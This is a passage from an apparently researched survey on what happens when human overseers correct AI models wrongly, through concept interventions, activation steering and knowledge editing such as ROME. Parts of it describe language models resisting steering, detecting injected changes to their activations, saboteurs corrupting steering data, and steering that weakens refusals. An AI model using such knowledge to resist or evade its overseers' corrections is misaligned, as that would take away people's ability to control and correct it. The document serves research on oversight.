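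Even a careful overseer can therefore do harm, because there are so many correct values they could change by mistake. In this study the damage was limited because the person still gave the final answer and could reject the edited model's answer. On emails, people were right 82% of the time when they edited something and 83% when they didn't. A system that acted directly on the edited model's answer would not have had this check.

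### An overseer who is unsure

A switch records the same value whether a person is 60% sure or certain. A slider lets people enter their doubt, but the model then has to use it sensibly. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) describe *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* as the first study of this in concept-based models. The 2022 paper on concept embeddings had already simulated false values, but entered them with full confidence.

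The invented knee readout (1.2 × spur + 0.9 × narrowing, threshold 1.5) shows how a radiologist's doubt can lead to a wrong diagnosis. If the narrowing value is 0.6 and she is sure there is a spur, she enters 1 and the score is 1.74. If she is only 70% sure and enters 0.7, the score is 1.38 and the diagnosis changes to "not severe", even though she was right that a spur was likely. She would have to be more than 80% sure to keep the right diagnosis. Entering 0.5 for "I don't know" is no safer, because it replaces the model's own estimate, which might have been 0.9.

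Collins and colleagues first simulated an unsure overseer. In one task, a model counted the ones among ten handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1. The overseer entered a random value between 0 and δ for each 0, and between 1 − δ and 1 for each 1, and the program blurred the digits to match. When δ is below 0.5, the value is always closer to the correct digit, but at 0.6 it is closer to the wrong digit one time in six. Even low doubt made edits much less helpful to both standard models and concept embedding models, and the embedding model's accuracy dropped sharply at 0.6. Results on chest X-rays were similar.

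#### CUB-S

The people who labeled the original bird photographs marked each judgment as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". To use these marks, a researcher has to decide what probability "probably" stands for, and Collins and colleagues found that accuracy after the edits could depend greatly on that choice.

So they collected new judgments in a dataset called CUB-S. Each of 89 crowd workers described two photographs using all 28 groups of concepts, which gave 4,984 graded judgments. For example, someone could rate a beak as 70% likely to be dagger-shaped and 30% likely to be pointed. About half of the photographs were ones the models had got wrong.

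Most of the workers were reasonably well calibrated, partly because many of the judgments were easy, such as giving "purple" a probability of zero. A few were very poorly calibrated. People tended to round small probabilities down to 0 and large ones up to 100, so some expressed more certainty than they should have. Many also gave exactly 50, the slider's starting position.

Concept embedding models performed poorly with these judgments. Some edits corrected a wrong species prediction, but others made a correct prediction wrong. This happened even when the program choosing each edit had access to the correct species and to what the person would enter.

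Training on uncertain labels restored part of the lost performance. On the digits, training with moderate uncertainty helped the model cope with a more uncertain overseer, but training with too much was harmful. On CUB-S, training with the older "probably" labels reduced the losses without removing them. The paper plots these results but gives no overall figure for how much performance training restores. On chest X-rays with real "uncertain" marks, training made little difference, perhaps because only 5% of the labels were marked uncertain. The number used to represent the overseer's "uncertain" mattered more. Entering 0 made edits less useful, because the model couldn't distinguish an uncertain finding from an absent one.

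Later work only partly accounts for overseers' mistakes. Bogani and colleagues chose switches over sliders because people may not know what a half-present concept means, and they criticize Furby and colleagues for using sliders on yes-or-no facts about cards. Some newer models learn when to consult a fallible human. Other work still often assumes a perfect overseer. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports gains of 12 to 14 points from "human intervention", but a program made the edits by inserting a concept that belonged to the correct class. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* also calls its label-based edits "human intervention".

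### Removing concepts for good

People can also prune a classifier by removing concepts they think it shouldn't use. The correction then applies to every later input. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had 30 people prune models in nine scenarios, each with a misleading association in the training data. According to Furby and colleagues' summary, the participants did better than random pruning and only slightly worse than an automatic method that chose the concepts whose removal helped most.

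In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six computer science graduate students to remove misleading concepts from two kinds of model. One used patches of images as concepts and the other used words. The tasks were to tell water birds from land birds and cats from dogs, in images where the background usually indicated the right answer. The table shows each model's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, such as water birds on land, and how often the two people who edited each model agreed.

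| Model and task | Agreement | Before | After removal | After removal and special retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, birds | 98% | 71.9% | 74.4% | 79.4% |
| Patches, cats and dogs | 82% | 52.4% | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| Words, birds | 51% | 25.8% | 13.9% | 51.9% |
| Words, cats and dogs | 45% | 84.5% | 73.9% | 89.3% |

Removing concepts helped slightly where people agreed and did harm where they didn't, but disagreement is probably not the main reason for the harm. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the word-based models did worse because they used only 10 to 30 concepts and relied heavily on the background, so little was left once it was removed. People were supposed to remove the background, so much of the loss was a side effect of correct edits. But when two people disagree about whether to remove a concept, at least one of them is wrong, so some removals must have been mistakes. The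 results for the word-based models also varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of about 15 points.

A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, did the same job with the word-based bird model and removed more concepts than people did. Accuracy on the worst group fell to 2.5%. Special retraining, which gave more weight to images with unusual backgrounds and altered some of the others, raised that accuracy to 58.3%. Ordinary retraining was less effective and let new background concepts, such as "water" and "bamboo", replace the old ones. Enouen and Galhotra didn't test deliberately wrong removals, but warn that inaccurate feedback can undermine the gains.

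Pruning is safer when the irrelevant concepts are obvious. In *An Iterative Feedback Mechanism for Improving Natural Language Class Descriptions* (2025), six people removed irrelevant concepts from lists of ten describing what an object detector should look for. All six made the same choices, and detection improved by 13% to 17%.

### Sliders for language models

People have also begun to steer language models with sliders. *DimSteer* (2026) gave 16 people sliders for the style of a text and compared them with ordinary written instructions to the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B. The software found and labeled the stylistic dimensions automatically, so a bad label could mislead a user. However, the study was designed to examine effort, control and preference, not the effects of choosing a wrong setting. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) explores similar controls for adapting a chatbot to a user's preferences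 in lifestyle planning.

In both cases the user is the authority on what she wants, so she is a much more reliable overseer than someone judging a medical image. Furby and colleagues cite a similar result from a document recommender, in which people improved their recommendations by 20% to 47% by editing the concepts in their own profiles. These studies are therefore poor evidence about an overseer who has her facts wrong.

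### Are people better at concepts than at answers?

Supporters of concept interventions often suggest that people can judge a concept more easily than the final answer. For instance, Balloli, Beery and Bondi-Kelly (2024) present an image search system in *Are They the Same Picture?* whose flexible concept edits are meant to lower the expertise needed to take part. They tested it with simulated corrections drawn from the true labels, so their results can't show whether less expert people get the concepts right.

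The study by Bogani and colleagues has figures for both concepts and answers, but from different people. Two of the researchers independently labeled the six concepts for every item. They agreed on 90% of the bird concepts and 74% of the email concepts. If both were right with the same probability q and made independent mistakes, then

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

which makes q about 95% for birds and 85% for emails. Lay people without a model got 73% of the birds and 76% of the emails right. Concepts come out ahead in both tasks, and by far more for the birds. The comparison flatters concepts, however, because the researchers knew the definitions better than any participant, and two people can agree because they share a mistake.

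In the bird task, the advantage should carry over to the answer. The researchers chose six features that all differ between the two species, so each is separate evidence for the same answer. Someone who was right about each feature 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get at least four of the six right in 99.8% of cases. The email concepts are less clear-cut, since whether a message has an "operational tone" is partly a matter of opinion. Even with the reference values for every concept, the email model was right only 93% of the time.

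Some evidence from the same people is less favorable to concepts. Participants with switches gave the right final answer 83% of the time in both tasks, but left 67% of the wrong bird concepts and 78% of the wrong email concepts unchanged. The instructions asked them to adjust any feature they disagreed with, even when they accepted the model's answer. But the bonus depended only on the final answers, so many people probably didn't bother. Furby and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the concepts that people identified in images varied widely and led to worse answers than the concepts the model identified.

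The claim is most plausible for a novice judging something unfamiliar from features that anyone can see. It is doubtful for experts. Dermatologists have practice in recognizing melanoma by its overall appearance, and the clinicians in Furby and colleagues' study diagnosed the lesions better than the model did, but their concept edits improved its diagnoses little or not at all.

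## Steering experiments with a wrong direction, strength or scope

An overseer who wants to steer a language model must find a direction in its activations, then decide how strongly to steer and on which inputs, and she can be wrong at each step. Only a few experiments steer a model wrongly on purpose. The others measure the side effects of steering that the researchers wanted.

### Building a steering vector

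Suppose a hospital's chatbot is too blunt with patients. The overseer collects questions, writes a polite and a blunt answer to each, and runs both through the model. If the activations had only two numbers, they might average (3, 1) for the polite answers and (1, 1) for the blunt ones. The steering vector v is the difference, (2, 0). Adding αv to the activations, where α sets the strength, should make new answers more polite if α is positive and blunter if it is negative.

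She could instead choose a sparse autoencoder feature labelled "politeness" and use its direction as v. She then doesn't have to write examples, but she depends on the label being accurate. With either method, researchers usually add the same vector at every token, whatever the input.

Mislabelled examples or a misleading feature label will give her the wrong v. If α is too large, even a good v will damage the text. A push that improves the blunt answers also affects answers that were already fine.

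### Mislabelled examples

In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for six behaviors, such as seeking power or wealth, in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They deliberately corrupted up to 40% of the 800 answer pairs used to build each vector, then measured how much steering raised the model's score for the answer that showed the behavior.

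In one test they swapped the labels in some pairs. If a share e of the pairs is swapped at random, the expected vector is

(1 − e)v − ev = (1 − 2e)v

When 20% of the labels are swapped, v keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its original length. With 40% swapped, it shrinks to 20%, and it reverses only when more than half the labels are wrong. In the measurements, too, swapped labels mostly shortened the vector. Steering still worked well until 10% to 20% of the pairs were wrong, then got markedly worse for most behaviors. An overseer who adjusts α until she sees the effect she wants would make up for most of the lost length without knowing why the adjustment was needed.

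Random mistakes cancel out, but a consistent misconception doesn't. Suppose the overseer thinks flattery is a kind of politeness, and in a fifth of her pairs the real difference between the answers is flattery, with a vector of (0, 2). Her steering vector becomes

0.8 × (2, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 2) = (1.6, 0.4)

so every push towards politeness now adds some flattery. Anderson and colleagues tested the same kind of error by replacing some pairs with pairs for another behavior. (They had saboteurs in mind, but a sincere mistake would change the average in the same way.) The vector turned towards the second behavior, and the model usually showed more of it, although in some tests on the two larger models it didn't. When the two behaviors already had similar vectors, the effects were smaller and less predictable, and steering towards the intended behavior sometimes even improved.

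Anderson and colleagues warn that a trait added by a corrupted vector could go unnoticed, because the intended behavior still appears and accuracy on 100 general-knowledge questions hardly changed. Collecting ten times as many examples didn't help, since the share of bad examples matters more than their number.

One fix is to replace the ordinary average with one that gives less weight to examples far from the center. A method by Lee and Valiant removed almost all the harm from swapped labels, except when 40% were swapped. Most of the other robust averages helped little. Even the Lee-Valiant method can backfire when the unwanted behavior resembles the wanted one, because it may treat the good examples as outliers.

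### Features with misleading labels

The "AI self-disclaimer" feature that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied in Qwen3-1.7B is a more surprising case than its behavior at high strength suggests. Their full sweep shows disclaimers becoming rarer in both directions:

| Steering strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

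An overseer who tested the label only by turning the feature down would see the disclaimers disappear and wrongly conclude that turning it up would produce more.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a more fluent example in Gemma-2-2B, where steering a feature with a similar label at a strength of −200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%. The share of answers in which the model called itself "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, and the text was about as fluent as before. They screened 50 features in Qwen for the same kind of switch and found no other coherent case. They attribute this to the text becoming incoherent at the strengths they tested, so the screen provides little evidence about how often labels are misleading.

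Corrections that are harmless separately can also do damage together, which an overseer who tests them one at a time would miss. Turning down any one of three Qwen features at a strength of −500 left recipes and repair instructions intact. Turning down all three at once produced a "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" with meaningless codes where the ingredients should be. Such codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers steered equally hard in random directions. Five other sets of three features never produced the codes in 360 answers, though they damaged the text in other ways.

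Steering in the wrong direction can also appear to have no effect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a 2026 audit of features in a toy network, a programming error pushed a feature the wrong way. The measured effect was exactly zero because the network's output stage cuts off negative values. Someone who saw that result could easily conclude that the feature had no effect and miss the sign error.

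### Inputs on which a vector works backwards

Even a vector built from correct examples can push some answers the wrong way. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat towards 36 behaviors, using 250 examples to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. On about a third of the questions, steering lowered the score of the answer it was supposed to favor. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behavior to 50% for the least reliable. A lower score doesn't always change the model's answer, because the drop may be smaller than the gap between the answers' scores.

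None of the seven ways of presenting the examples clearly did better than the rest, even though the resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions. Steering was stronger and misfired less often when most pairs of examples differed in roughly the same direction. It also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped little along the vector. An overseer can check both conditions before steering.

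Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes the misfires to behaviors that no single straight direction can represent well. Sarcasm makes a convenient invented example. Say that an answer is sarcastic if its wording is warm and its content hostile, or the reverse:

| | Hostile content (0) | Friendly content (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cold wording (0) | Sincere | Sarcastic |
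| Warm wording (1) | Sarcastic | Sincere |

If all four cases are equally common, the sarcastic and sincere answers both average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference between the averages is zero, even though the two numbers determine exactly which answers are sarcastic. Choosing another direction doesn't solve the problem. For example, adding warmth makes a cold, hostile answer sarcastic but a cold, friendly answer sincere.

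Features from sparse autoencoders can have the same problem, so *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* proposes measuring how consistent a feature's effects are across contexts before relying on it.

Misfires make it harder for an overseer to learn from results whether a push was right. Suppose right and wrong pushes misfire equally often. If they misfire on a third of inputs, one improved answer only doubles the odds that the push was right. For the most reliable behavior, where pushes misfire on 3% of inputs, one improved answer multiplies the odds by about 32. For the least reliable, it leaves the odds unchanged.

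These figures come from one 2023 model answering multiple-choice questions, so newer models might misfire more or less often.

### Too much strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived how damage grows with α in a simplified language model. For small α, the rise in the model's average loss is roughly

kα²

where k depends on how unevenly the vector affects the possible next words. Doubling the strength therefore does about four times the damage. Meanwhile, the probability of the steered concept follows an S-shaped curve, so there may be a range of strengths where the concept is clearly present and the text is still good.

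The proof assumes that the model already predicts its data perfectly, so any change makes it worse. It therefore doesn't cover corrections that fix a real mistake. But when Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered eleven real models and measured their loss on a million tokens of web text, the loss also rose in both directions.

At very large α, the damage levels off. The network rescales its activations before it picks the next word, so a very large αv outweighs everything else and the output no longer depends on the prompt. One suggested way to choose a strength is to find the largest α that doesn't break the text, then look below it for the one that brings out the concept best at an acceptable loss. An overseer with the wrong concept could follow this procedure perfectly and end up choosing the best strength for that wrong concept.

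Increasing the steering strength α doesn't make steering more selective. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that under plain steering towards one value, the effect on that value and the spillover into other values grew roughly in proportion. Correcting for the overlap between the values kept the spillover below 50%.

It isn't clear whether larger models cope better with a bad steering setting. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026), which used steering to generate text in languages with little training data, found that larger models coped worse. A wrong vector, or a bad combination of layer and strength, caused dramatic drops in performance in Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B. The 8B and 9B versions improved at almost every strength when steered at their early or middle layers.

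### Feature steering compared with prompting

The simplest alternative to steering is to tell the model what to do. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Auto Steer takes a request in plain language, generates contrasting examples, and chooses which features to steer and how strongly.

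Two Llama models answered 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, in an experiment with 14 requests such as "be funny" or "be concise". Another language model graded each answer out of 5 for how well it followed the request, and again out of 5 for coherence.

| Model and method | Follows request | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
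| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| 8B, steering | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70B, steering | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Accuracy on the smaller model was 66% with prompting and 46% with steering, and on the larger model it was 87% and 73%. Compared with no request, steering lowered accuracy by about 18 points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one. The larger model lost less, unlike in the experiments on low-resource languages, but the methods and tasks differ too much to establish how model size affects the loss.

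Scores varied widely between requests, which the averages don't show. The steered 8B model scored 60.8% when asked for concise answers, but fell to 24.7% when asked for educational and accessible ones, about what guessing among four options would give. Part of the drop came from formatting, since answers without the required tag counted as wrong.

Prompting looks harmless here partly because it had little effect, raising the 70B model's behavior score by only 0.02. A fairer comparison would have both methods change the behavior by the same amount and then compare the harm they cause.

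None of the 14 requests was a mistaken correction, so the experiment measures only the side effects of intended steering. Presumably the same side effects would occur if an overseer asked for the wrong thing. An overseer who unwisely requested humor might get an unwanted joke, but with Auto Steer on the 8B model she would also have got twice as many wrong answers. Accuracy under that request was 32.2%.

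### Three kinds of specificity

A steering method can pass a general test like MMLU and still change something important. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, separate three questions that people tend to run together:

- *General specificity* asks whether the text stays fluent and unrelated abilities survive.
- *Control specificity* asks whether closely related behavior that should stay the same does so.
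- *Robust specificity* asks whether that related behavior also holds up on unusual or adversarial inputs.

For the hospital chatbot, the first would cover arithmetic. The second would cover whether a more polite chatbot still tells patients plainly that a symptom is dangerous, and the third whether it still does so when a patient pleads for reassurance.

In one study, steering against needless refusals and against answers that contradict a source document mostly achieved its aim and kept general and control specificity, but it consistently failed on robust specificity. Steering for an unrelated purpose can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

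Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier methods and benchmarks, of which eight checked general specificity in some form, two checked control specificity and none checked robust specificity. In their own tests of five steering methods, four changed MMLU accuracy by at most seven points. Auto Steer's loss was much larger, so large losses in general ability don't seem inevitable. An overseer who relied on MMLU would also have seen little wrong with those four methods.

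Some side effects may be unavoidable, though. *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* (ICML 2026) shows that erasing a harmful concept from a model's activations without making the model less useful is feasible in linear settings but not in the general non-linear setting. The sarcasm table gives a rough idea of why. No straight line separates the sarcastic answers from the sincere ones, and erasing both warmth and friendliness would remove the sarcasm, but the overseer wants to keep both of those traits.

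Its remedy is to first train the model to identify any unsafe concept in a request before deciding how to respond. This makes harmful and benign requests easier to separate with a simple boundary. If the model hasn't had this training, an overseer could have exactly the right target and still do harm.

### Do models resist a wrong push?

Unlike concept bottleneck models, language models don't always produce the output an edit is meant to cause. The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a small test of this with a deliberately false target. The author had Claude, Anthropic's language model, build a vector from the difference between "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara, a kind of falcon, and then ask Gemma 3 models of several sizes what type of bird it was.

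The smaller models started answering "owl" while they could still solve simple coding problems, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the false answer. The three smallest models showed the same pattern on two more questions, one about Sydney and Canberra and one about Venus and Mercury, and the usable range of strengths was narrower in bigger ones.

This evidence is thin, because the author measured the loss of ability with five Python questions, derived each vector from a single pair of words, and acknowledges a possible lack of skill at steering. One commenter suggested steering at more layers, and another argued that better vectors might work on large models. The author guesses that large models store well-known facts more redundantly, which would make those facts hard to override with one vector. If so, a mistaken overseer would have less protection on obscure facts,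 where she is also more likely to be mistaken.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied what happens later in a steered answer. They gave five models 38 requests for explanations and steered each answer with a random, irrelevant feature. For each feature, they set the strength so that the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100.

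Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupted itself while being steered. Asked how to calculate a probability while a "body positions" feature was active, it began with standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and started again. The second attempt scored 75 and included a stray reference to optics. The model restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved theirs in fewer than 1%. None of the models restarted in 7,892 answers without steering.

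The model doesn't need to detect the steering to restart, because reading its own off-topic text is enough. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to an unsteered copy of the model, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% in the matched steered runs. About 95% of the unsteered copy's restarts helped, compared with half of those under steering.

Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. They compared continuations under steering after three different beginnings:

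| Text before the continuation | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| A clean, on-topic passage of the same length | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

About half of the improvement comes from the model having relevant text to continue from. The rest could come from the correction's particular wording or from something inside the model.

An instruction to stop and get back on track raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. Training an 8B model on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the share of restarts that helped did not change.

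This kind of resistance offers little protection against a plausible mistake. McKenzie and colleagues stress that the model can't distinguish harmful steering from helpful steering, so it may also resist a good correction. The incorrect steering in their experiments was easy to detect because it was unrelated to the question. If steering made the model answer "Sydney" to a question about Australia's capital, the answer would be wrong but on topic, so there would be no irrelevant content to detect.

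#### Reporting an injected concept

Some models can apparently report that someone has tampered with their activations. In the usual test, researchers inject a vector for a concept and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarizes earlier results in which Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

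Whether a model detects an injection depends heavily on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model nearly always denied an injection. When the model was first shown a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. Training improves detection even more. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that much smaller models can learn to detect steering reliably, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a best result of 95.5% accuracy on concepts that were not in the training data.

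Other researchers doubt that models can detect changes to their activations without being trained to. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injecting a concept into Llama-3.1-8B made it more likely to say "yes" to any question, including "Can humans breathe underwater?", and that this fully accounted for its apparent detection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) included a condition with no change to the activations and found no evidence that models' reports track such changes. A general tendency to say "yes" is a harder explanation to apply to the Claude and Qwen results, which had almost no false alarms, so the models may differ.

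Even a reliable detector of this kind would be of limited use to a mistaken overseer, because she already knows that she is steering the model. It could help a user or an auditor who doesn't know about the steering. But a report of an injected concept shows only that someone changed the activations, not whether the change was a mistake.

### Incoherence as an alarm

An overseer who sees gibberish will probably turn the steering off, and the model then returns to normal at once. A false fact written into its weights can't be undone as quickly. In the caracara test, she would have stopped because of the incoherence before a large model gave the wrong answer. Visible restarts can also help. If Llama-3.3-70B restarts in 7.4% of answers, and the answers are independent, she has a 90% chance of seeing at least one restart in 30 answers. The chance is 30% for a model that restarts in 1.2% of answers,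 the highest rate among the smaller models.

But incoherence is mostly a sign that the steering is too strong. It also appears when the overseer is right, as it did with the intended requests in Sprejer and colleagues' experiment, so an overseer who takes it as a sign that her goal was wrong would abandon good corrections. And if she lowers α until the text reads well again, the model may still be steered in the wrong direction without anyone noticing. The corrupted vectors, the "we" voice in Gemma and the owl answers from small models all involved little or no loss of general ability or fluency.

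Automatic checks can also miss degraded text. At a steering strength of +500, the standard check flagged none of the 96 Qwen answers, but only 12 passed a stricter check of repetition and vocabulary variety, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Coherence is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. Sprejer and colleagues found that the least coherent answers were right 30% to 35% of the time and the most coherent 70% to 90%.

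Incoherence is therefore an unreliable protection against an overseer who has the wrong target. It also does a lot of damage, because while it lasts the model's other answers get worse too, even those unrelated to the overseer's mistake.

### Steering only when a detector fires

*Conditional steering* narrows the scope of steering by adding a detector that controls when it is applied. Early versions use a yes-or-no trigger. CAST, for example, steers only if the activations are similar enough to a stored pattern.

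Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the trigger with a sliding scale. For each token, a detector gives a number g between 0 and 1, and the new activation is

(1 − g) × original + g × steered

When ordinary steering adds αv, conditional steering adds gαv. In one illustration, ordinary steering towards "pear" puts pears into answers about anything, while conditional steering does so only when the prompt is about fruit.

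The detector is a simple classifier at each layer, trained to tell examples of the unwanted behavior from neutral examples that steering should leave alone. The researchers train it on the average activation of a whole text, because nobody has labelled which words make a text toxic, and then apply it to single tokens. If a layer holds little information about the behavior, the detector's output g stays near 0.5 and steering there is about half as strong. A more cautious designer can skip such layers.

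The effect of an unsure detector depends on the margin. Suppose a full push changes a score by 0.3 and the margin is 0.24. At g = 0.5 the score changes by only 0.15, which is too little to change the answer. This prevents a wrong push from causing an error, but also stops a right push from fixing one. A yes-or-no trigger would apply either the whole push or none of it.

A hypothetical example shows how much a detector can help when the steering direction v is right. Of 1,000 requests, 50 need steering. Steering fixes 60% of those (30 requests) and spoils 10% of the others (95 requests).

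| Detector | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| None, always steer | 30 | 95 |
| Catches 90%, false alarms on 5% | 27 | 5 |
| Catches 90%, false alarms on 30% | 27 | 29 |

The detector makes a harmful correction useful, but the benefit disappears once false alarms exceed about 28%. Missed cases do much less harm here, because they only leave an existing mistake in place.

Steering triggered by false alarms has made answers to ordinary tasks worse. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that steer a token only if it falls on the dishonest side of a learned boundary. Overall, both preserved general abilities better than steering every token. With Llama-3.3-70B, however, many tokens from ordinary tasks lay close to the boundary or on the dishonest side. One method moves every token on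 that side to a fixed target. Its answers beat the unsteered model's in only about 9% of comparisons, no better than steering every token. The other method reflects each token across the boundary, so a token just over the boundary moves very little. Its answers won about 42% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss.

A detector also limits the damage if v is wrong. Suppose a wrong v spoils 60% of the answers it acts on. Steering all 1,000 requests would spoil 600. With the better of the two detectors in the table, steering acts on about 93 requests and spoils about 55. But those errors are harder to find. Someone who checks 20 random answers would almost certainly see a spoiled one if all requests were steered, but would have only a 68% chance of seeing one with the detector.

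The detector won't always catch the overseer's mistake, because it may have been trained on the same mistake. In the sliding-scale method, the same examples of unwanted behavior help to build the steering vector and train the detector. If the overseer wrongly labels plain warnings to patients as "blunt", the vector will push the chatbot away from giving them, and the detector will flag any it still gives.

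## Knowledge editing when the new fact is false

A wrong knowledge edit stays in the weights and affects everyone who asks about the fact, whereas the overseer can switch steering off. The margin also protects less against a wrong edit than against a wrong concept intervention, because the editing algorithm searches for a change big enough to produce the new answer.

### How a rank-one edit works

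Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME (rank-one model editing). To find where a language model stores a fact, they scrambled the subject in sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", so the model could no longer answer "Seattle". They then restored one activation at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring activations in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had a large effect.

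They therefore treat a weight matrix W in one middle layer as a store of keys and values. The *key* k is the vector of activations that the subject's name produces, and the *value* v = Wk is what the layer returns for it. An edit has three steps:

1. Find the subject's key k*, by averaging its activations over about 50 short random texts that end with its name.
2. Search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is, while hardly changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a".
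3. Make the smallest change to W that links k* to v*.

The third step has an exact solution:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator of Λ is the value the editor wants minus the value the layer currently returns. The matrix C describes the directions of the existing keys, and *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) notes that ROME estimates it from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that C⁻¹ shifts the change away from directions that many keys share, so that it disturbs fewer stored facts. The change is "rank-one" because it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

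In an invented example with two dimensions, the two numbers in each value are scores for Seattle and Paris. W has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the Space Needle's key is (1, 1), so the layer returns (2, 0), meaning Seattle. The editor wants (0, 2). Of five other stored keys, four are (1, 0) and one is (0, 1), so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

- C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1)
- (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = 1.25
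- Λ = (−2, 2) / 1.25 = (−1.6, 1.6)
- the change to W has the rows (−0.4, −1.6) and (0.4, 1.6)
- the new W has the rows (0.6, −0.6) and (0.4, 1.6)

| Landmark | Key | Value before | Value after | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | Paris |
| Four with the common key | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | Seattle |
| One with the rare key | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−0.6, 1.6) | Paris |

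The edit changed the Space Needle's location to Paris, as requested, but it also changed one other landmark's location to Paris. Without C, it would have changed the other four as well. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to keep facts apart. But C protects only what the layer returns for other subjects, and the calculation does not depend on whether the Space Needle is really in Paris.

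### Benchmarks made of false facts

The Space Needle edit was deliberately false. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that almost all evaluations change a model's answers from true to false. A made-up fact is convenient because the model can't have learned it in training, so if the model repeats it, the edit must have worked. The benchmarks therefore already measure what happens when a mistaken overseer edits a model that was right, and a high success rate means the edits usually introduced the error. Hase and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting a model's errors, so an overseer's wrong edits may succeed more reliably than her right ones.

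Two benchmarks from 2023 tested what else an edit changes. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) presents 5,000 edits. Some insert true recent facts, while others give a wrong answer of the right type, such as London as the capital of France. Each edit comes with questions about facts that should change or stay the same. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, the model should also list Prince as that person's sibling, and name the new sibling when asked about "Prince Roger Nelson". It should still list his real sister and name the same mother.

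Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods could change the target fact, but often failed to change the facts that followed from it. Larger models did better, and edits to well-known subjects led to more logical errors. The best method left the weights unchanged and stated the new fact in the prompt.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQUAKE*, used questions that take two to four steps. In one case, they changed the creator of the film *WALL-E* to James Watt and moved the headquarters of the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. Asked where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters, the model should then answer "Beijing" instead of "Emeryville", the home of Pixar. These are the results for GPT-J, with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that edits several layers:

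| | Recalls the edited facts | Multi-step questions | Multi-step, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

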